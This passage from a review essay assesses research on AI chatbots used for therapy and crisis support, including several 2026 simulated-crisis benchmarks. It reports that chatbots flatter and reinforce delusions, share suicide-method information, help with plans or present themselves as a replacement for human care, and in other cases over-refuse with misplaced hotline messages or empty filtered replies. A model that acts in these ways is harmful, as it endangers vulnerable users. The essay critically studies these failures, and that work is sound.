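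There are several reasons not to lean too hard on these scores:

- The raters knew that they were reading a chatbot's sessions, which may have influenced their scores.
- The scale's designers meant it for audio or video recordings. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), which tested whether language models could score real therapy sessions, notes that a transcript lacks the tone and pacing on which a few of the items depend. The chatbot lost any credit for a kind tone of voice, but it also could not lose points for sounding bored.
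- The human scores came from past studies with different clients and different raters. A therapist with a severely depressed client has a harder job than a chatbot with a student who worries now and then.
- The second model deserves some of the credit for keeping the sessions in order. A company could build a product in the same way, but someone who opens an ordinary chatbot has no such timekeeper in the background.

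The scale also omits part of competence here, since none of its eleven items covers whether the therapist checked for suicide risk. Even a high score would not guarantee good results, because skill and outcome are only loosely related in human therapy.

### Ratings of single replies

Much of the research comparing chatbots with therapists has used single replies. For *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy. The 13 clinicians who answered nine scenes each knew they were competing with ChatGPT. The clinicians voted for the best of one another's answers, and the research team chose the best of ChatGPT's. For each scene, 830 American adults each saw one of the two winning replies, chosen at random, and guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it. They also rated the reply on five questions, such as whether it was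 caring and whether a good therapist would say it.

Readers recognised the therapists' replies 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51% of the time, little better than chance. On a scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' 26.1. The gap is only a third of a point per question on a seven-point scale, though Hatch and colleagues call it large, with a d of 1.63. They got this d by dividing the gap by a spread of about 1 point. The ratings that the paper's model predicts have a spread of about 3 points, which would give a d of about 0.5.

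ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long. When the researchers used software to score the replies for empathy, ChatGPT scored higher, but most of the difference disappeared once they adjusted for length and for the kinds of words in each reply. With only 36 replies to analyse, that adjustment is imprecise. Still, readers may partly have been rewarding thoroughness, which is easier in a written reply than in a live conversation. The same problem affects *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, which tested language models against eight trainee therapists. The models performed strongly, but the trainees had to answer with pencil and paper, which may explain why they wrote less.

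Readers' ratings depended more on who they thought had written a reply than on who actually had. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8. Some of this gap may exist because readers who disliked a reply decided that a machine had written it. But if even part of it is prejudice against machines, the graduate students who scored Herbener and colleagues' chatbot may have marked it too low.

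Clinicians are better placed than the public to notice a reply that is pleasant but wrong. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, showed 54 psychologists and doctors ten replies to five invented patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition of persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Human therapists had written half of the replies, and the downloadable model Llama 3.1 had written the rest. The clinicians did not know which were which, but they guessed correctly for 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's. On a five-point scale, they rated the model's replies 4.00 for overall quality and the therapists' 3.96. The model scored somewhat higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower on helpfulness. In comments, clinicians called the model's replies polished but generic, at times too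 empathetic, and not challenging enough.

Not every study of chatbot replies finds that models excel at warmth. *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), in which people rated nine models on 500 counselling conversations, found them strong on safety and information but inconsistent on empathy and helpfulness. Such results may depend a good deal on which models researchers choose, how they instruct them and who rates the replies.

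Rating single replies is inexpensive, and it lets raters compare a therapist's and a model's answers to the same message without knowing who wrote which. It is a sensible way to find out whether a model can draft messages for a therapist to check and edit, as Lamm and colleagues set out to do, but a much weaker test of whether the model could do the therapist's job.

One reason is that the scene's writer has already selected the relevant facts. In a session, the therapist has to find them, often by asking about something the client did not mention. The client can also answer "no, that isn't it", and the therapist then has to drop an attractive idea and try another. A reader cannot judge either ability from a single reply.

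Mistakes also accumulate over a session. In a session of 49 messages, a chatbot writes about 24. If each reply has a 97% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all 24 are sound is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. A rater who saw one reply at random would nearly always approve of it, yet more than half of the sessions would contain a mistake. Human therapists make mistakes too, but most of their mistakes do no lasting harm, because the therapist notices that the client has gone quiet and returns to the problem. A rater can't judge this ability to repair mistakes from a single reply either.

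A session can go wrong even if no single reply is bad. For example, a student may be exhausted because he works nights to pay off a debt. If the chatbot attributes his exhaustion to perfectionism early on, it may spend half an hour sensibly and kindly helping him lower his standards.

### Older and newer models

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an early study using session-level ratings, compared language models with human peer counsellors over whole CBT sessions. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*: the models followed CBT guidelines more closely but were worse at showing empathy and cultural understanding. They also review work which found that models of that period resembled low-quality therapists more than high-quality ones. Scholich and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots were good at validation and reassurance,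 but gave too much direct advice without asking enough questions first, and relied on generic interventions.

Some of these weaknesses recur in a more recent, more detailed study. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o that guides a young person through planning rewarding activities. They generated 48 complete sessions in which GPT-4o also played the users. Ten clinicians (two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees) rated the sessions on 14 components of the treatment, scoring each from 0 to 6, where 3 counted as satisfactory.

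The chatbot completed all seven phases of the treatment in every session and scored 4.03 on average. It did best at assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98), and worst at explaining why rewarding activities improve mood (2.92). The clinicians found it structured, clear and safe. They mainly criticised its clinical reasoning, especially its judgement of whether an activity, a reward or a solution to an obstacle was suitable and realistic for the person. For example, a depressed teenager might say he enjoys gaming alone until three in the morning, and a chatbot can add that to a weekly plan without assessing whether it contributes to his depression.

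The simulated users were an easy test for the chatbot. The clinicians rated them 1.23 out of 6 for difficulty and 2.75 for authenticity. They also noted that the simulated users readily came up with activities they would enjoy, which many depressed people find hard. Real users would probably have exposed more problems.

Of the seven scores for general therapeutic ability, Kuhlmeier and colleagues' chatbot scored lowest on rapport, at 4.12, whereas warmth was a strength of Herbener and colleagues' chatbot. The instructions may explain the difference, because Kuhlmeier and colleagues limited their chatbot to 30 words per message, and it is hard to sound warm in 30 words while moving on to the next phase. So rapport seems fairly easy for developers to raise or lower. But both chatbots had trouble judging what suited the individual.

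Kuhlmeier and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models, which may well tailor their suggestions better. To keep up with new models, some researchers use another language model as the judge. *Mind Companion* (2026) did this with replies from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and human therapists. The judge rated the models above the therapists on every dimension. It also found more than 94% of the models' replies consistent with acceptance and commitment therapy, the treatment in question, compared with 65% of the therapists'. *Mind Companion* suggests that the therapists were drawing flexibly on other methods, in which case their lower score for consistency may reflect good judgement.

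*TherapyGym* (2026) also used an AI judge to score eight models, each of which talked to simulated patients for five turns. All eight did best on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness and struggled with agenda-setting and homework. Five turns leave little room for homework, so the low scores may exaggerate the problem.

AI judges may also overlook how a chatbot handles a client's resistance, which is the hardest part of a therapist's job. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) tested 19 models on simulated clients, some of whom resisted the counsellor's suggestions. The judge gave general-purpose models the highest scores. But when clients resisted, these models mostly went back to explaining things and asking for information instead of addressing the resistance. Their clients remained cooperative, and the judge scored the smooth conversations well. A human therapist could also keep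 sessions pleasant by never mentioning that a client has skipped the homework three weeks in a row. The paper promotes a rival system, so it has an interest in criticising the standard method, but its counts of what each model did support the criticism.

### Testing whether a chatbot understands a case

Ratings of understanding are still raters' impressions of how a conversation reads. Functional understanding is more specific, and researchers can test for it.

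The most direct method is to change one decisive fact in a case and see whether the plan changes. *MedEinst* (2026) does this in general medicine, giving a model two versions of a long case that differ in a single detail of the patient's history. In one pair, the patient previously had a collapsed lung in the first version and a blood clot in a deep vein in the second. The symptoms are the same in both, so a model that matches the overall picture to a familiar diagnosis will miss the change.

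In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the model has to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct, and then answer the new version. For a question about a dose of the blood thinner heparin, it changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, and its answer changed accordingly. In another case, it treated the patient's sex as decisive by changing a 24-year-old man to a woman, but then gave the same answer as before.

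A mental health version would be simple to write. Suppose a woman has slept four hours a night for a week and has argued with her family. In one case, she is exhausted and has stopped going out, so a plan to get her out and active makes sense. In the other, she isn't tired, has three new business ideas and has spent her savings. She may be manic, and she needs a prompt psychiatric assessment before anyone encourages her to do more.

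Researchers should score such cases in pairs, because a chatbot that recommends more activity to everyone would get half of the individual cases right but would never get both cases in a pair right. They should also include changes that should not affect the plan, such as the name of the woman's town, because a chatbot that alters its plan whenever any detail changes is not basing it on the person's situation either.

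Another method uses a case formulation, the therapist's account of what keeps a client's problem going. A good formulation lets the therapist predict how the client will react in different situations. If a man avoids dinners with colleagues because he expects them to notice his shaking hands, he should be calmer when he talks to them by phone, or when he eats a sandwich with them instead of soup. Researchers could give a chatbot the first half of a real client's record, ask for a formulation and some predictions, and check the predictions against the second half. They could then compare its accuracy with that of clinicians and of someone who knows only the diagnosis and guesses what is typical.

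Clinical psychologists have rated formulations written by language models, but a formulation can read well and still be wrong about the client. Herbener et al. and Kuhlmeier et al. each studied single sessions, so they could not test whether a chatbot's account of a person was still accurate the following week.

The remaining method is to check whether something a user says early on shapes later replies. Some common designs make this impossible. In a test on real therapy dialogues, *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* gave GPT-4 only the client's latest message, to save money. The model could have produced excellent replies without knowing anything the client had said before. *PsychEval* (2026) comes much closer to testing this, with counselling cases that extend over several sessions and scores that follow the client's progress through them. Progress alone would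 not show that earlier statements shaped later replies, though, because a client can make progress with a counsellor who has forgotten much of what they said.

A sharper test would compare two nearly identical conversations, in which one user mentions in her fourth message that she used to have an eating disorder and the other mentions that she used to play the cello. Thirty messages later, each asks for help getting fit before a wedding. If the chatbot offers both users the same diet with a daily calorie target, it has not used what the first one told it. Asking it directly whether she has ever had an eating disorder would be a weaker test, since a program can retrieve a fact on request and still fail to use it unprompted.

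### Does an alliance require a person?

Moore and colleagues argue that even a chatbot that passed all of these tests could not replace a therapist. They separate practical barriers, which a better model might overcome, from foundational ones, which they think may be impossible to overcome with anything like today's language models. The therapeutic alliance is their main example of a foundational barrier.

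They reviewed ten documents that professional bodies in the United States and Britain publish or recommend for clinicians, and nine of these stress the therapeutic alliance, the relationship between therapist and client. They say that the outcome of therapy depends on the quality of this relationship, which must be between people because empathy requires experiencing what someone is going through and caring deeply about it. They argue that a language model cannot fill the therapist's role in the alliance because it has no identity and nothing at stake in the relationship.

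Moore and colleagues say some people prefer chatbots because confiding in a program can feel less shameful when no one is listening. They also see this ease as a limitation, because part of therapy is practising being vulnerable in front of another person, including the discomfort, and a client can't practise that with a program. They accept that talking to a language model reduces some people's depressive symptoms, and that it may help autistic people practise for conversations with others, but they regard these as supportive uses, not as therapy.

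The obvious reply is that functional skill is enough. People accept operations from surgeons who do not care about them, and a woman who wants to ride in a lift again may need a good plan and some encouragement more than a relationship. The studies that Moore and colleagues cite also cannot show that a therapist must be human, because every therapist in them was. Users' high scores on alliance questionnaires are a weaker reply, because nobody disputes that a person can feel attached to a program.

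The disagreement is easier to test if we ask what the stakes are supposed to do for the client. One possible answer, Herbener and Damholdt's genuineness gap, is that kind words help less when the client knows that nobody meant them. Herbener told Dolan that one of the field's big open questions is whether a chatbot's positive regard serves the same clinical function as a person's. Researchers could investigate this without deceiving anyone. Half of the users could receive chatbot messages that they knew a therapist had read and approved, while the other half received equally good messages that no one had read. If the first group improved more, that would indicate that it matters to clients whether a person has endorsed the words.

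Having something at stake may also matter because it leads a therapist to act. A therapist who is worried about a client can phone the next day or arrange a hospital admission. In the United States, therapists also have a legal duty to protect anyone a client credibly threatens. Moore and colleagues count a chatbot's inability to act in these ways as a foundational barrier too, but it looks more like an organisational problem. A company can employ clinicians with the authority to step in, as the teams behind Therabot and Kai did, even if the chatbot does not care about anyone.

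Moore and colleagues' argument is strongest when another person is part of what the client needs. A widower who has confided in nobody since the funeral may be looking for someone who knows what he has been through and would notice if he stopped coming. A program might say everything a good listener would say and still not give him that. The argument is much less convincing for a student with mild anxiety about presentations, for whom functional skill may well be enough. The chatbot would still need that skill, though, and Herbener and colleagues' chatbot reached the adequate score with fewer than half of such students.

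## Simulated conversations with users in crisis

Researchers test how a chatbot handles a crisis by playing the user themselves, writing a script, or having another AI model play the user. These tests have repeatedly found chatbots that talk warmly with users but respond badly to signs of danger.

In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* (2025), Sobowale and Humphrey assessed the four therapy chatbots that were most popular in OpenAI's GPT Store in May 2024. All four were built on GPT-4o and had more than 5,000 conversations each. Two reviewers tested them with two fictional users and filled in a 34-item checklist, with each section scored from 0 to 1. All four chatbots scored at least 0.75 for therapeutic alliance and boundaries and at least 0.83 for conversational ability, but only 0.67 to 0.75 for monitoring and risk evaluation. All four scored 0 for therapeutic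 approach, which covers whether a chatbot names a recognised kind of therapy and uses its techniques.

Sobowale and Humphrey concluded that the chatbots built rapport well but did not handle safety and privacy adequately. The risk score is hard to interpret because it covers both symptom tracking and responses to suicidal users. A chatbot could lose points for having no way to record a user's mood or for mishandling a suicidal message, which is a far worse failing.

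In one experiment, Moore and colleagues tested models with a questionnaire adapted from the US National Stigma Studies. In another, they examined the models' replies to clients with delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or mania. To help the models perform as well as they could, they gave them a summary of what clinical guidelines require. The models still expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions, which among human clinicians often leads to worse care and misdiagnosis. Some replies encouraged delusional thinking, which Moore and colleagues thought was probably caused by sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

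Larger models, and models that were new in April 2025, had the same problems. Moore and colleagues limited their conclusions to systems much like those available that month, and companies have since released several generations of models. The results are therefore good evidence about the models people were using in early 2025, but weak evidence about current ones.

### Why a trial can miss a dangerous chatbot

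A trial of ordinary size cannot settle whether a chatbot is safe in a crisis, because too few of its participants will have one. In the Kai trial, 336 students used the chatbot. Suppose 2% of them had reached a crisis, or about seven people, and the chatbot had handled all seven well. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seven successes in a row is (1 − p)⁷. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

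p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35.

A chatbot that fails about one in three people in crisis could therefore still have a perfect record in the trial. One that fails one in ten would handle seven crises without a mistake 48% of the time.

To bring the upper bound down to 1%, researchers would need to observe about 300 crises without a failure. If 2% of users have a crisis, that would take a trial with about 15,000 people using the chatbot, whereas the Kai and Therabot trials had 442 between them. Real trials are even less informative than their size implies, because they exclude many of the people most at risk and have clinicians ready to step in.

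Small failure rates matter because so many people use these systems. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has reported that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT failed 1% of them, it would fail 12,000 people a week.

Researchers can stage 300 simulated crises cheaply and without risk to anyone. The resulting bound applies only to people who behave like the simulated users, so the choice of who plays those users matters a good deal.

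### Five tests from 2026

Much of the evidence on current chatbots comes from five tests. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) scored replies against a separate checklist for each conversation, which an AI model drafted and clinicians rewrote. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians check the ratings of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated users with several kinds of psychological vulnerability and tested whether conversations became riskier as they went on.

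The other two tests are more specific. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose chatbots with companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a suicidal user turns down a referral.

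| Test | Who supplied the user's messages | Who scored the replies | Chatbots | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians and crisis counsellors | Three AI judges, checked against three clinicians on 75 conversations | 25 models | 718 for each model |
| Bentley and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 | Six clinicians, and AI judges | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 90 |
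| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, checked against 27 clinicians | Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta | 810 |
| Liao and colleagues | Gemma 3 | GPT-5.4, using definitions that six experts reviewed | Replika, three Character.AI characters, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 | 960 |
| Nepal and colleagues | A fixed script | Mistral Small and Grok 4.3, with one researcher checking 100 replies | 17 models from eight companies | 2,550 |

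### From noticing danger to getting someone help

Handling a crisis takes several steps, and a chatbot can fail at any of them. VERA-MH separately rates whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms the risk by asking about it, and guides the user to human care. It also rates whether the conversation is supportive and whether the chatbot is open about its limits. For the woman who has given away her cat and paid her rent up to Friday, detecting the risk means recognising that she may be preparing for suicide. Confirming it means asking her directly whether she is thinking of suicide. Guiding her to care might mean giving her the number of a crisis line and encouraging her to call a friend who can come over.

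In half of the 90 conversations that Bentley and colleagues studied, the chatbot created a high potential for harm, according to the AI judge, by failing to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. In about 56%, it did so by not adequately guiding the user to care. The most common failure of this kind was not pointing the user to both professional care and a trusted person, which happened in 23% of conversations. In another 12%, the chatbot did not direct the user to a specific 24-hour crisis service. In two conversations, it shared information about suicide methods.

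Chatbots do much better when users state their suicidal thoughts outright. All the scripts that Nepal and colleagues used in September 2026 began this way, so they did not test whether a chatbot would notice an indirect hint. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations and asked about the user's safety in 73%.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reported new research finding that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often left out referrals. This was probably the work of Rein and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI, who published the same finding that month. The typical model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying a crisis, 70.3% of those for offering practical resources and only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. It met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and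 98.2% of those for not moralising. Most models were therefore much better at avoiding bad replies than at doing everything the clinicians wanted.

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the model left out at least one step that clinicians had specified for connecting the user to help. Of 200 such cases that the researchers examined, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If those 200 are typical, about 2% of the recognised crises (5.5% of 35.3%) ended with no route to human help. In most of the other cases with a missing step, the guidance was incomplete or too general.

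The models did only slightly better in more urgent situations. They met 70.0% of the weighted criteria when the user was planning to act and 71.9% when the user was already acting.

To find out why models left things out, Rein and colleagues showed them pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the model's own reply had missed. When given the criterion, the models could usually identify the reply that met it. Without the criterion, they mostly did not rate that reply as the better one. When a missing item concerned resources, 39% of the models' explanations defended leaving it out. Rein and colleagues leave open whether these results reflect poor judgement by the models or clinicians' checklists that require too much in one message.

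Their scoring also favours long answers, since a longer reply can meet more of the checklist's criteria. One model scored best on five of the seven dimensions, and its typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the typical model. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Brevity earns no points, even though somebody in acute distress may not read 747 words.

### Recognising danger and still making it worse

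Liao and colleagues tested each product as the public uses it, including any instructions and filters the company has added. They simulated six people from different age groups in Singapore, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. Every conversation lasted 20 turns. The AI judge marked each harmful feature of the chatbot's replies, such as agreeing with a hopeless belief, discouraging contact with other people or helping with a plan.

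The table shows how many conversations contained at least five of these marks.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

A chatbot could recognise the danger and still respond harmfully. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but nearly as many contained five or more harmful marks. The companion apps often listened without judging. With users who had no plan, they did so about 60% as often as the general-purpose chatbots, but they referred these users to crisis help in only 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. A user who rated the companion apps for warmth might well have rated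 them highly.

The companion apps also did worse in the most serious conversations, those with users who had a plan. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations with users who had no plan, but in only 17% to 28% with users who had one. Across the companion apps, replies that took the place of professional care rose from about two per conversation to nearly six. In contrast, the share of GPT-5.5 conversations with five or more harmful marks fell from 23% to 10%.

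The exact percentages warrant caution. One reply can receive several marks, so five marks may not mean five bad replies. The six experts approved the definitions of harm, but that isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 applied them accurately. GPT-5.4 also judged GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company. Even so, the gap between 10% and 92.5% is too large for a modest scoring bias to explain, and the lowest score went to a competitor's model.

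### What changes as a conversation goes on

A chatbot that answers a first message well may do worse later in the conversation. In tests by Rein and colleagues, models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single exchanges and 68.5% in longer conversations. This difference is only weak evidence that replies get worse, because nearly all of the longer conversations had just three messages from the user, and their cases may have been harder.

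Weilnhammer and colleagues followed conversations for up to ten turns and scored every reply. Their simulated users had signs of depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each also wanted something from the chatbot, such as agreement with a false belief, permission to do something risky, or a relationship to depend on. Concerning behaviour by the chatbot increased as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had signs of mania or psychosis.

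Weilnhammer and colleagues' proposed explanation is that ordinary support can reinforce the user's particular problem. Imagine a man who has slept three hours a night for a week and says he has never thought so clearly. The chatbot admires his energy. He says he is leaving his job to start a company, and the chatbot helps him write a plan. By the time he asks how to put his savings into it, the chatbot has encouraged him for half an hour, though no single reply would have looked alarming on its own.

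An experiment supports part of this account. The researchers took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, and let each conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower for concern, on a scale from 1 to 10, than those in an unchanged copy of the conversation. The effect was small but did not noticeably fade, which suggests that an early reply influences later ones.

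Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concern, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Since Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other model's in the original test. The researchers did not retest the other models this way, so the size of Claude's lead is uncertain.

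These figures do not show how often ordinary users get such replies. The model playing the user had instructions to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once it succeeded. Some of the increase over time may therefore be due to the simulated user's persistence. Persistence alone does not explain the results, because simulated users without a psychological vulnerability got much less concerning replies to the same kinds of request.

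Problems may grow in still longer conversations. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one Google model misbehave. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often excessive agreement with the user. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated courses of therapy for alcohol problems. The simulated patients' levels of hopelessness and confidence changed and carried over from one session to the next. In 369 sessions with six AI systems, the AI sometimes affirmed a patient's delusions or failed to calm a suicidal crisis.

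### When the user turns down help

People in crisis often do not want to call a hotline. To see how chatbots respond when users refuse, Nepal and colleagues had their simulated user decline every referral, up to ten times, in polite stock phrases. The user then asked to change the subject and moved on to medieval history.

The chatbots all began in nearly the same way but differed widely after the first refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated its recommendation, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals out of a possible ten, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped repeating the recommendation after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner, so newer models are not safer in every respect.

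Chatbots persisted with the referral through only 1.26 more refusals when the user intended to act than when the user had a passive wish to be dead. But the odds that they returned to the referral after the change of subject were about ten times as high when the user intended to act. A chatbot that returned to it 25% of the time after a passive wish would do so about 77% of the time after a statement of intent.

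A chatbot can be persistent without giving good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. A counsellor might think the Claude models' approach was more useful, or might worry that the models had stopped trying to involve another person. Nepal and colleagues say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

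The chatbots urged users to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of those. Repeating the same phone number does not help a woman who refuses to call because she waited 40 minutes the last time she rang a crisis line, though she might accept a text service. It also does not help a woman who refuses because she is afraid of losing custody of her children and needs to know what a counsellor would have to report.

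The chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (the rank correlation between persistence and this behaviour was −0.80). This behaviour may comfort someone who feels alone at the time, but suicide prevention usually aims to connect the person with other people.

### The harm that caution can do

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots are already too quick to bring up hotlines, and that companies design refusals and stock referrals largely to protect themselves from legal liability. In its example, a teenager who talks about her distress for the first time and gets a standard hotline message may conclude that talking was a mistake and not try again. The message may also be useless to someone who has had a bad experience with a hotline or cannot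 afford the care it recommends.

Kaveladze and colleagues would rather have chatbots act like the teachers, clergy and other laypeople who train as "community helpers". These helpers ask directly about suicide, stay with the person, and work out a next step the person can take. A chatbot could, for instance, help someone rehearse a call to a crisis line. They still want chatbots to explain that trained people are more reliable, and to recommend emergency care when someone needs it, even if the user objects.

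The paper presents an argument, not a new experiment. Several of its contributors have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and it suggests legal protection for companies that follow agreed guidelines. That interest is a reason for caution, but the paper's central point is reasonable. A filter that detects danger will usually produce many false alarms, because most users are not in crisis. If 20 of 1,000 users are in crisis, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else, it will flag 18 people in crisis and 49 who are not. Nearly three-quarters of its automatic hotline messages will then go to the wrong people. A caring question would do those 49 people much less harm than a refusal to continue.

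*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models on 250 scenes from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma. In this treatment, the client deliberately relives a frightening memory in a therapist's presence and learns that the distress is bearable. Reassurance at the wrong moment can interrupt this process. Three AI judges scored the replies and recorded 274 cases in which a model inserted crisis resources where they did not belong. Three of the models also told the client "you are safe" in more than a third of their replies. In 49 cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite treated the client's memory as an emergency in progress, and in one of these it told a client recalling a hostage-taking to follow police instructions.

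The same replies could be appropriate for a frightened person who contacts a chatbot alone, so the errors come from misunderstanding the situation as much as from excessive caution. They are also avoidable, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent only two of the 274 misplaced crisis messages, compared with 139 from Gemini Flash Lite.

The paper's title claims more than its experiment supports. To show that safety training causes these errors, researchers would need to compare a model before and after the training, but this study compared different finished models. The most dramatic result, a collapse in the quality of replies at "imminent risk", comes from only six scenes. An AI model had assigned the risk levels, and in one of the six scenes the client was remembering the hostage-taking and was in no danger at the time. The judges also agreed poorly about which replies were therapeutically appropriate.

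Blanket refusal does not seem to be the main problem with most current models. Rein and colleagues found that models did not refuse by default when a user's intention to cause harm was explicit. The filters companies place around models may be a bigger concern. One model in their test returned no text in 34% of conversations with an escalating pattern, but in less than 1% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored these empty responses as safe, even though they left an agitated person without an answer.

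A chatbot can be both too slow to ask about suicide and too quick to give a phone number. The low rate at which chatbots ask about barriers suggests that many make both mistakes. A good test therefore has to include people who are in danger and people who are not, and penalise both mistakes.

### Do the scores predict what happens to real people?

A test needs reliable scoring before it can predict anything, and VERA-MH's scoring has become more reliable. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reported that, in trials of an earlier version, clinicians gave matching ratings only 48% of the time when judging whether a chatbot had detected risk, and 36% when judging whether it had acted appropriately. The developers then broke the judgement down into more specific questions. When Bentley and colleagues tested the new version, agreement between clinicians was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement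 and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

In more than a quarter of the remaining disagreements, one clinician rated a chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it as having a high potential for harm. The AI judges matched between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm, depending on the model used. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

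The simulated users were less convincing than the scoring. Clinicians rated them an average of 3.4 out of 5 for realistic presentation and 2.9 for realistic communication. When clinicians rated how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, only 37% of their ratings matched that user's instructions. This weakness is important because people who say little are the hardest to recognise. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with 100 user profiles instead of ten, and instructions that make the simulated users less polite and quicker to leave a frustrating conversation. Its users may be more realistic, but the earlier validation does not automatically apply to it.

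In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, individual clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41 with each other and at 0.49 with the AI judge's. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but neither was very reliable. The clinicians did find the simulated users realistic, rating them 4.15 out of 5 on average.

Even perfect agreement with clinicians would only show that an AI judge shares their opinions. No one has shown that a chatbot's score on any of these tests predicts whether real users get help, attempt suicide or recover. Rein and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this, and they found only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. Medical schools have a similar problem with their long-standing use of actors to assess trainees. Steenstra and colleagues report that no study has shown that these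 assessments can detect or predict harm to real patients.

Questionnaire scores from simulated users are also uncertain evidence of how real people would fare. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a simulation in which the simulated user's scores on measures such as the PHQ-9 got worse in 34.4% of conversations with popular character-based chatbots. Those scores are a language model's predictions of how such a person would answer, and nobody knows how closely they match what a person would have felt.

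A bad result in a simulated conversation is useful even without proof that simulations predict how a chatbot will behave with real users. If a chatbot helps a simulated user with a suicide plan, it could send the same reply to a person, so its developer has good reason to fix it. A good result supports a weaker conclusion, because real users will say things that no script or simulated user has included.

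A service with human staff could test whether one of these scales predicts outcomes by scoring its real crisis conversations and then following up, with users' consent, to learn who had reached a clinician or a friend within a week. If people got help equally often after high-scoring and low-scoring replies, the scale would not be measuring what a person in crisis needs.

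## User reports and records of real conversations

Real users, unlike simulated ones, can tell researchers whether a chatbot helped them, and the companies that run chatbots have records of what their products wrote. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use either user reports or company records.

### Turning to a chatbot in a crisis

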